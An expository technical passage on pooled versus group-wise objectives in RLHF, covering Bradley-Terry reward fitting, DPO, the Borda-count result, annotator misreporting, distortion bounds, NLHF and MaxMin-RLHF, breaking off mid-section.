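# Pooled versus group-wise objectives in reinforcement learning from human preferences

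## How comparisons from many people become one training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Annotators compare responses because most people cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score but can usually tell which of two is better. The method became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists as RLHF, supervised instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF is used mostly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

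Annotators disagree on some comparisons, but training needs a single number to maximize, so their disagreements must be resolved at some step before that number is produced. Pooled and group-wise methods start from the same pipeline but handle this step differently. A pooled reward model is one reward function fitted to all annotators' comparisons together, with no record of who made them. A group-wise objective first computes a reward or a loss for each group of annotators, then combines the results.

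### From choices to a reward

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply affirms the user's faith and expresses hope that it will bring strength. Another is secular and suggests that healing takes time.

Before anyone compares replies, developers train the pretrained model further on good answers that people have written, because a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later work, it involved about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The resulting model is the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.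 It is a policy, which means that for any prompt $x$ it gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

Reward modelling comes next. The model produces candidate replies, annotators choose among them, and a second network learns to predict the choices by giving each reply a score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

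$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. To fit the rewards, developers look for the function that makes the observed choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one passed over, that is the function with the smallest loss

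$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose 100 annotators each compare the two replies once, and 60 choose the secular one. If $d$ is the secular reply's reward minus the other's, the average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

The number 0.41 reflects only that 60 percent of those hundred people chose the secular reply. Sixty convinced secularists and forty convinced believers would produce the same number as a hundred waverers who would each pick the secular reply six times in ten. The usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model is closer to the second case, with one underlying reward and choices that vary randomly around it.

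Comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the rewards of both replies leaves their difference at 0.41, so the loss does not change. In general, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ fit any set of comparisons equally well, whatever the function $f$, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Developers choose an overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average, while the recipe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescales rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's own outputs. The choice of level is harmless with one reward function, but with several groups, each group's reward has its own undetermined constant, which can matter a good deal.

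### From a reward to a policy

In the last step the language model itself changes. Starting from the reference model, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on responses that the reference model rarely gave. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model can get high scores for bad responses. It also helps to keep the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Developers set the constant $\beta$, which controls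 the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. (A constant added to every reward for the prompt goes into $Z(x)$ too and cancels, so the shift that comparisons cannot detect does not affect the policy either.) For the two replies, the solution multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives each reply half the time. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives the secular reply 60 percent of the time, exactly the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 69 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 98 percent. So a weak penalty turns a modest majority among annotators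 into near-unanimity in the model, and it does this without any error in the reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues run the solution backwards: if a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any difference between two responses. Call what remains $s_\pi(x,y)$: it is $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model did. Put $s_\pi$ into the Bradley-Terry loss where the reward stood and the result is a loss on the policy itself,

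$$L(s_\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which ordinary supervised training can minimise. On the hundred annotators it has its minimum where the secular reply leads by 0.41 in $s_\pi$, and that is the same policy as before. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, checks the inversion on a toy problem about replacing a worn engine. True rewards of 1.0 and −0.5 come back as 0.24 and −1.26: both have slipped by 0.76, and the gap of 1.5 is intact. Rawat also points out that DPO inherits whatever pooling does to disagreement, since the comparisons go in just as anonymously.

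Pooled and group-wise objectives can recover a preference only if annotators compared replies that differ on it, and often they would not have had the chance. Zhang and colleagues sampled 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that in 60 to 80 percent of cases a set of four samples from a model contained no response leaning towards traditional values, or none leaning towards economic and physical security. When they instead prompted one model to write four replies representing diverse values, the win rate of models fine-tuned towards a chosen value against the untuned model rose from roughly chance to about 70 to 90 percent. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preferences in that test, so it isolates the effect of the candidate replies.

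### Groups and their shares

A group, here, is a set of annotators whose comparisons an analyst treats together: the people from one country, say, or of one age band, or a cluster that an algorithm has found in the choices themselves. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write $p_u$ for the preference probability within group $u$ and $\eta(u)$ for the group's share, the probability that a comparison comes from that group. The pooled preference is then

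$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

Suppose the hundred annotators form two groups, one of 80 people, 56 of whom choose the secular reply, and one of 20, 4 of whom do. The pooled figure is still $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. A group reward is a reward function fitted only to one group's comparisons. The larger group's reward is higher for the secular reply by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, while the smaller group's is higher for the spiritual reply by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

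$\eta$ measures shares of the data, not of the population. An annotator who labels a thousand pairs counts ten times as much as one who labels a hundred. The shares also depend on who is hired to label. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators were mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia.

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, people would split roughly 84 to 16 on each, though some pairs surely divide people more than others. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons, so they could not easily tell which prompts divided people. Later datasets are better suited to this question. Zhang and colleagues compare three datasets. HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, has 169,352 comparisons from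 115 annotators but does not record which annotator made each choice. PRISM records this for 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, but has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and for 2,582 of its prompts at least ten people judged the same set of responses.

### Where the disagreement gets settled

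Pooling settles it in the data. Nobody has to write down a rule for weighing the 80 against the 20, because the shares $\eta(u)$ and the form of the loss already amount to one. Rawat describes the outcome as a single score that summarises an aggregation rule, and not as a neutral "human preference". (The rule has a close relative in voting theory, the Borda count, which ranks a response by the average share of comparisons it wins.)

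The alternative is to keep the group rewards separate and combine them into one score with an explicit formula, called a welfare rule. One such rule is a weighted average, where the weights may be equal or may be the groups' shares. Another is the minimum, which uses only the lowest group reward. Suppose that, on a common scale, the secular reply is worth 8 to the larger group and 2 to the smaller, while a mixed reply that offers both kinds of comfort is worth 6 and 5. The secular reply scores higher under the share-weighted average (6.8 to 5.8), but the mixed reply scores higher under the minimum (5 to 2).

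Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, show that the equal-weight average and the minimum are two points on one dial. For $N$ rewards their family of rules is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is defined as the plain average, which is the utilitarian choice. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Values in between give the worse-off extra weight but still count everyone else.

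It also matters whether the minimum is taken for each response or for the whole policy. Park and colleagues score each response by the rule and then maximise the expected score. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate each group's expected reward under a policy and then choose the policy whose lowest group reward is highest, which is the max-min objective. Suppose each of two replies is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other. The first method scores both replies at 0, so mixing them gains nothing. Under the second, a policy that gives each reply half the time is worth 0.5 to both groups, and no policy does better if we ignore the KL penalty. For an average with fixed weights, it makes no difference whether groups are combined before or after taking the expectation.

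Every approach so far produces a single policy, which gives a believer and an atheist the same distribution of responses to the same prompt. A group-conditioned policy $\pi(y \mid x, u)$ also takes the user's group $u$ as an input, so it can answer each group differently. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this in 2022 after concluding that no system could match everyone's preferences at once. They added that someone would still have to decide whose preferences to condition on. Park and colleagues develop a version that sorts annotators into clusters and tunes one policy for each. Using more clusters fits each policy more closely to its annotators but leaves fewer comparisons to train it on.

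Conditioning on group helps less when the groups are internally divided. If all hundred annotators get the secular reply, 40 of them get the reply they did not choose. If each group instead gets the reply its majority chose, 28 annotators still get the one they did not choose, 24 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller.

### One disagreement

Real populations do look divided in this way. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, offering them replies written to express different values, and found wide variation within every country, which a separate model for each country would not remove. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a smaller exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to value-laden prompts. They broadly agreed with the company's written rules for its models, but the report describes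 cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone".

In the example of the grieving user, sixteen of the twenty people in the smaller group preferred the spiritual reply. A single policy trained on the pooled comparisons with $\beta = 0.1$ gives members of that group the secular reply more than 98 percent of the time. Another million comparisons from the same mix of annotators would only make the estimate that 60 percent prefer the secular reply more precise. A policy that always gave the spiritual reply would suit those sixteen, but it would also give that reply to the 56 people in the larger group who preferred the secular one.

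## What a pooled reward model maximises

Take the grieving user's two replies again, with $d$ as the secular reply's lead in reward. If annotators in group $u$ choose the secular reply with probability $p_u$, their comparisons have an average loss of $-p_u\log\sigma(d)-(1-p_u)\log\sigma(-d)$. The pooled loss is an average over all comparisons, so each group's term gets a weight equal to its share $\eta(u)$:

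$$L(d)=\sum_u \eta(u)\big[-p_u\log\sigma(d)-(1-p_u)\log\sigma(-d)\big]=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),\qquad p=\sum_u\eta(u)\,p_u.$$

The groups drop out at the second equals sign, and only the weighted average $p$ remains. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d)-p$. Setting it to zero gives the pooled reward gap:

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Pooling therefore averages probabilities and then converts the average into a reward. Averaging the group rewards would reverse these steps. The order makes little difference in the running example, where the pooled gap is 0.41 and the share-weighted average of the two groups' gaps is $0.8\times0.85-0.2\times1.39\approx0.40$.

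But let the smaller group become firmer, so that its members choose the spiritual reply 99 percent of the time instead of 80. Their own reward gap more than triples, from 1.39 to 4.60. The pooled probability only slips from 60 percent to 56, and the pooled reward still favours the secular reply, although the average of the group rewards now favours the spiritual one. A group that supplies 20 percent of the comparisons can never move $p$ by more than 20 percentage points, however much its members care. (Chakraborty and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about what a single reward can do for such a group.)

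### The weights count comparisons

Because $\eta(u)$ is a share of comparisons rather than people, a group gains weight by labelling more. Suppose the 80 people in the larger group label 10 pairs each, and the 20 in the smaller group, who are keener or have more free time, label 50 each. The smaller group now supplies 1,000 of the 1,800 comparisons. Although nobody's preferences have changed, $p$ falls to 42 percent and the spiritual reply gets the higher pooled reward.

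The shares can also differ from one question to the next, since annotators do not all see the same prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on average over questions, the pooled model affects everybody's welfare exactly as a lottery over annotators would. For each question, the lottery draws one annotator at random, in proportion to their share of the labels on that question, and chooses as that annotator would. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that the questions after deployment resemble those in training, and that the model chooses between two options with the fitted probabilities. The tuned model with $\beta=1$ behaved this way in the two-reply example, giving the secular reply 60 percent of the time.

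Reweighting the data is the simplest correction. To give group $u$ weight $\omega(u)$, a developer multiplies the loss on each of the group's comparisons by $\omega(u)/\eta(u)$, which makes the pooled probability $\sum_u\omega(u)\,p_u$. To count every person once, the developer divides each annotator's loss by the number of pairs they labelled, which in the example brings $p$ back to 60 percent. Giving the two groups equal weight makes it 45 percent. Reweighting is very easy to implement, but the developer needs to know who made each comparison, and Anthropic's HH data do not include that. It also magnifies noise, because a careless click by someone who labelled only three pairs now has a large effect.

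After reweighting, probabilities are still averaged first, and a single reward still comes from that average. The ceiling on a small group's influence changes from 20 points to $\omega(u)$, but reweighting does not make a minority within a group any more visible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if weights vary by question as well as by person, they can reproduce any reward gap between the lowest and highest individual gaps on each question. Such weights can therefore reproduce a true average of individual rewards. But calculating them requires everyone's individual rewards, and a developer who had those could average them directly.

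### Three replies and the Borda count

The fitted reward reproduces $p$ exactly when there are two replies, but in general it cannot when there are three. It then has to match three pairwise probabilities with only two independent reward gaps, since the gap between the first and third replies must equal the sum of the other two. Even if each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a mixture of the groups usually does not, so the fitted reward cannot match all three probabilities.

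Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how. They proved that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c}p(a\succ c),$$

where $m$ is the number of responses and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. Response $a$ gets a higher reward than response $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$.

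The theorem assumes that developers draw the pairs uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, that they collect unlimited comparisons, and that the reward function can give any response any value. Real reward models are neural networks that share parameters across all responses, so the last assumption holds only approximately.

A short proof starts from the slope of the loss. At the best fit, the slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which works out to

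$$\sum_c\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_c p(a\succ c)\quad\text{for every response }a.$$

The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $a$, summed over its opponents, and the right-hand side is its actual win rate, summed the same way. The fitted rewards therefore give the correct total for every response, though they may mispredict individual match-ups. Let $S(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$ be the total for a response with reward $t$. $S$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$, so one response has a higher reward than another if and only if it has a higher total. Dividing the total by $m$ gives the Borda count.

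A pooled reward model can give its highest score to one reply even when a majority of annotators prefers another. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank a secular reply first, a spiritual reply second and a reply that only quotes scripture third. The other 40 rank the spiritual reply first, the scripture second and the secular reply third. The secular reply beats each rival 60 to 40. But the spiritual reply beats the scripture 100 to 0, so it wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, against 60 percent for the secular reply. The fitted reward model scores the spiritual reply 0.31 above the secular one, and so predicts that 58 percent of annotators will prefer it, when only 40 percent do. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both replies equally often, the tuned model gives the spiritual reply about 21 times as often as the secular one. Without the scripture reply in the data,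 the secular reply would score higher, so the choice of candidate replies can matter as much as the choice of annotators.

### What the Borda count leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but the students who needed the grant may never learn how to afford college.

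Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the 20 percent who need the information and −1 to everyone else. The average value is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, so mentioning the grant is better on average than leaving it out, but it still loses 80 percent of its comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the share of responses that the annotator likes less, counting ties as half, and averages these shares over annotators. An annotator's favourite response therefore gets no higher a share if their education depends on it than if they barely care. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not treat this as purely a defect, since a method that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences in a population could be dangerous.

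The loss of intensity is sometimes harmless. If annotators' utilities scatter around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The scatter must also satisfy a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions meet. These conditions need not hold for contested questions, where opinion is split on some replies and nearly unanimous on others. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each response a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and made its utility $a$ for everyone when $a$ was below 0.8. Above that, the utility was $2a$ for half the population and 0 for the other half, so the average was still $a$. The Borda count rose to about 0.9 just below the threshold and dropped to 0.45 just above it, and the fitted utilities followed it rather than the average.

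Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility if it is given only anonymous comparisons and outputs one score per response.

They also looked for the effect in reward models for language. In the HH data, some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on both halves is not told which criterion produced which label. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25 percent for the pooled model. The data here mix two instructions rather than two populations, but the mathematics is the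 same.

To address this, they predicted a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, so that disagreement shows up as a wider spread. Scoring each response by the first percentile of that distribution reduced the figure to 13 percent in the better of two versions. Accuracy at predicting helpfulness judgements fell from 68 percent to 66 percent.

The theorem establishes how the responses rank, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the rewards are. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two reward functions with the same ranking lead to the same policy without a KL penalty but generally to different policies with one. Pooled RLHF therefore matches Borda count exactly only in the limit of a weak penalty.

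### Why it can pay to lie

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training has the same problem. In the three-reply example, the 60 secular annotators lose even though a majority prefers their reply to either alternative. If 21 of them pretend to prefer the scripture to the spiritual reply in order to lower the spiritual reply's average, that average falls to 59.5 percent and the secular reply wins.

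Wojtowicz and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite result, that honesty is always the best strategy when annotators choose without noise. Their result differs because their model, like the lottery over annotators, keeps answering two-way questions with the fitted probabilities. An annotator who falsely reports preferring scripture to the spiritual reply then only makes the model choose scripture more often when those two are the options. The 21 annotators gained because the policy chose the reply with the highest reward, and a weak KL penalty makes real policies behave much more like that.

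Noise restores the incentive to misreport even in the lottery setting. Someone who mildly prefers the secular reply, and would honestly pick it 70 percent of the time, does better by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any such exaggeration is better for the rater than honest reporting, and that larger exaggerations are better than smaller ones. I expect few paid contractors would bother, but volunteers who know their votes will shape a model's politics have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

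### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify the loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The constant $\kappa$ controls how reliably choices follow utility. (They write it as $\beta$, which is used above for the strength of the KL penalty.) If a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 percent of comparisons, then $\kappa=\log 99\approx4.6$. Both responses in a pair come independently from a distribution $\mu$, and the number of users goes to infinity, so none of the loss is due to a shortage of data.

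Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\tau}\ \mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\hat\pi)}.$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. The bounds are for the worst possible population. Developers normally use a penalty on the KL divergence. Gölz and colleagues use a hard limit $\tau$ instead, but they show that every policy trained with a penalty is also optimal for some limit.

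Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic function is curved. At $\kappa=4.6$, a utility difference of 0.1 moves a user's probability of choosing the better option from 50 percent to 61 percent, and a difference of 1 moves it to 99 percent. A difference ten times as large therefore has only about 4.3 times the effect on the choice. As a result, about 4.3 users who each prefer one option by 0.1 cancel out one user who prefers the other by 1, although together they have less than half as much at stake.

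Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from this. Let 19 percent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81 percent value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the comparisons contain no trace of the difference. With many responses and one comparison per user, any method can find the special one only by luck. As the majority's stake shrinks towards zero, with the group sizes adjusted to keep the split even, the ratio approaches

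$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and $\kappa$. At $\kappa=4.6$ it is 2.34.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method might be able to identify the people who always choose the special response, because a record of who chose what can contain information about how strongly people prefer a response that the anonymous totals lack. In that case, the bound covers only methods, such as pooled training, that give little probability to a response that loses to every other one head to head.

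### Nash learning from human feedback

The method that reaches this bound, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), estimates how often each response beats each other response instead of fitting a reward. It then looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists because the search amounts to a symmetric game in which two players each pick a policy and the payoff is the margin of victory. In the three-reply example without a KL limit, NLHF always gives the secular reply, which beats each of the other two 60 to 40.

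The proof of its guarantee is short. Let $\pi_N$ be the NLHF policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility within the limit. By construction $\pi_N$ wins at least half of its comparisons against $\pi^*$. Writing $\ell$ for the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and $\kappa$, Gölz and colleagues show that for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \kappa\big(\tfrac14u-\ell v\big).$$

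Averaging this over users and over both policies' responses gives $0\le\tfrac14\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi_N)-\ell\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi^*)$, so the distortion is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\kappa)$. This bound holds for any reference model or KL limit the developer picks, and however the pairs were sampled.

Pooled training does worse, and DPO shares its bounds because it reaches the same policy in this set-up.

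| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, or DPO | More than $D(\kappa)$ and at most $D(\kappa)^2$; at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | Can grow exponentially in $\kappa$; no bound at all for some ways of pairing responses |
| NLHF | $D(\kappa)$ | $D(\kappa)$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | $D(\kappa)$ | $D(\kappa)$ |

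At $\kappa=4.6$ and without a KL limit, pooled training can therefore lose more than a factor of 2.34 but never more than 5.5. NLHF's advantage applies to the average user. In the example, it always chooses what a 60 percent majority prefers, and its guarantee doesn't cover any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this gap with a group-conditioned policy.

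### Why the KL limit makes things worse

The exponential bound comes from an example with three responses. In a numerical version with $\kappa=4.6$ as before, 5 percent of users value response $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. The remaining 95 percent value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0. The comparison data contain $c$ 99 times as often as either of the others, so the rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how often they beat $c$. Because 5 percent of users strongly prefer $b$, it beats $c$ 5.9 percent of the time, while $a$ beats $c$ only 5.0 percent of the time, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$.

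Without a KL limit this would not matter, since $c$ has the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose the reference model almost never produces $c$ and produces $a$ and $b$ about half the time each. A moderate KL limit lets the policy move freely between $a$ and $b$ but keeps $c$ out of reach. Pooled training moves the policy to $b$, which has an average utility of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for $a$. The loss is a factor of four, and Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially as $\kappa$ rises.

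Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently and the distortion of pooled training has no upper bound, whatever the value of $\kappa$. They raise the same worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

The example requires annotators to spend nearly all their time on a response that the model hardly ever gives, and such a mismatch may be unlikely in practice. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, so that annotators compare the reference model's own responses.

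In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse pooled training with reward clipping, which keeps the fitted rewards within a fixed range. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If no response is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ can be about 4.6. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion grows as $\kappa B$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\kappa$, and no method can guarantee a better rate.

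That removes the most alarming result, at least for clipped rewards. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* somewhat overstates the guarantee when it describes the model trained on matched distributions as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". A bound proportional to $\kappa$ does not specify the constant, and even the optimal guarantee at $\kappa=4.6$ allows a policy to deliver less than half of the achievable utility.

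Whether the distributions match depends on how developers collect their data. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators mostly compared outputs of the models in training, which keeps $B$ small. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' replies has less reason to expect a match. Deliberately varying the replies, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, also moves the comparison data away from what the reference model would generate, and it makes the replies in a set depend on one another.

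### Gains and losses that cancel

Distortion measures the total loss. In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues traced this loss to individual data sources, each consisting of one annotator's answers to one question. For each source, they calculated how average welfare would change if training gave that source slightly more weight. The effect equals how far the annotator's choice probability differs from the pooled model's, multiplied by how much welfare changes when the model's answer to that question moves.

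These effects average to zero at the pooled solution when weighted by each source's share of the data. If the weights maximised average welfare, each effect would be zero. In the college example, pooled training stops at a point where more weight on the low-income students' answers about grants would still raise average welfare, and more weight on the high-income students' answers would lower it.

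The first half of this result, that the effects cancel, holds for any training method that responds smoothly to its data weights, because increasing every source's weight by the same proportion changes nothing. The second half is more important. Welfare does not appear in the pooled loss, so nothing in that loss pushes the separate effects towards zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also used 15 features of the responses in the Community Alignment data to estimate the individual preferences of 2,387 annotators, then simulated several ways of combining those preferences. When annotators chose almost without noise, pooled training left some of them worse off than a model that picked between responses at random would have. So did the policy that maximised average utility with full knowledge of everyone's preferences.

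## Learning a reward for each group and raising the lowest

Pooling can lose a small group's preferences before policy training begins. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, which fits a separate reward to each group and then trains one policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. They motivate it with what they call an impossibility result, a theorem about how pooling disadvantages a group. That disadvantage is real, but any single policy, including the max-min one, creates a disadvantage of the same kind.

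### How far the pooled reward is from a group's own

Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity of two groups $i$ and $j$ as the total variation distance between their preference probabilities, $\mathrm{TV}(p_i,p_j)$. For a single pair of replies, this is the difference between the two probabilities. In the example of the grieving user, 70 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller one choose the secular reply, so the diversity is 0.5.

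They take rewards to be linear, $r_\phi(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response and $\phi$ contains a weight for each feature. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that reproduce the pooled preferences and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that reproduce group $u$'s. With unlimited data, the distance between them satisfies

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},\qquad \epsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\ne u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j)>0.$$

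Here $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the comparisons, and $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. Group $u$ must differ from a comparison group $j$ more than any other group does.

With only two groups, the subtracted term is zero, so $\epsilon=0.5$ in the example. For the smaller group, $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, the difference between its own 20 percent and the pooled 60 percent. For the larger group, it is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, the difference between its own 70 percent and the pooled 60 percent. Dividing by $4D$ converts a difference in probabilities into a difference in weights.

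With more groups the bound can become very weak. Suppose a third group chooses the secular reply 25 percent of the time. It is almost as far from the larger group as the 20 percent group is, so $\epsilon$ falls to $0.5-0.45=0.05$. Pooling may serve both dissenting groups badly, but the guaranteed mismatch is now tiny because they resemble each other. (The proof uses "minority" for the group with the most distinctive preferences, whatever its size.)

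### What the "impossibility" amounts to

Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under a policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximises it. The alignment gap is what the group loses by getting $\pi$ instead:

$$\mathrm{gap}_u(\pi)=F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi).$$

For the policy trained on the pooled reward, Chakraborty and colleagues state that

$$\mathrm{gap}_u(\pi_{\text{pooled}})\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

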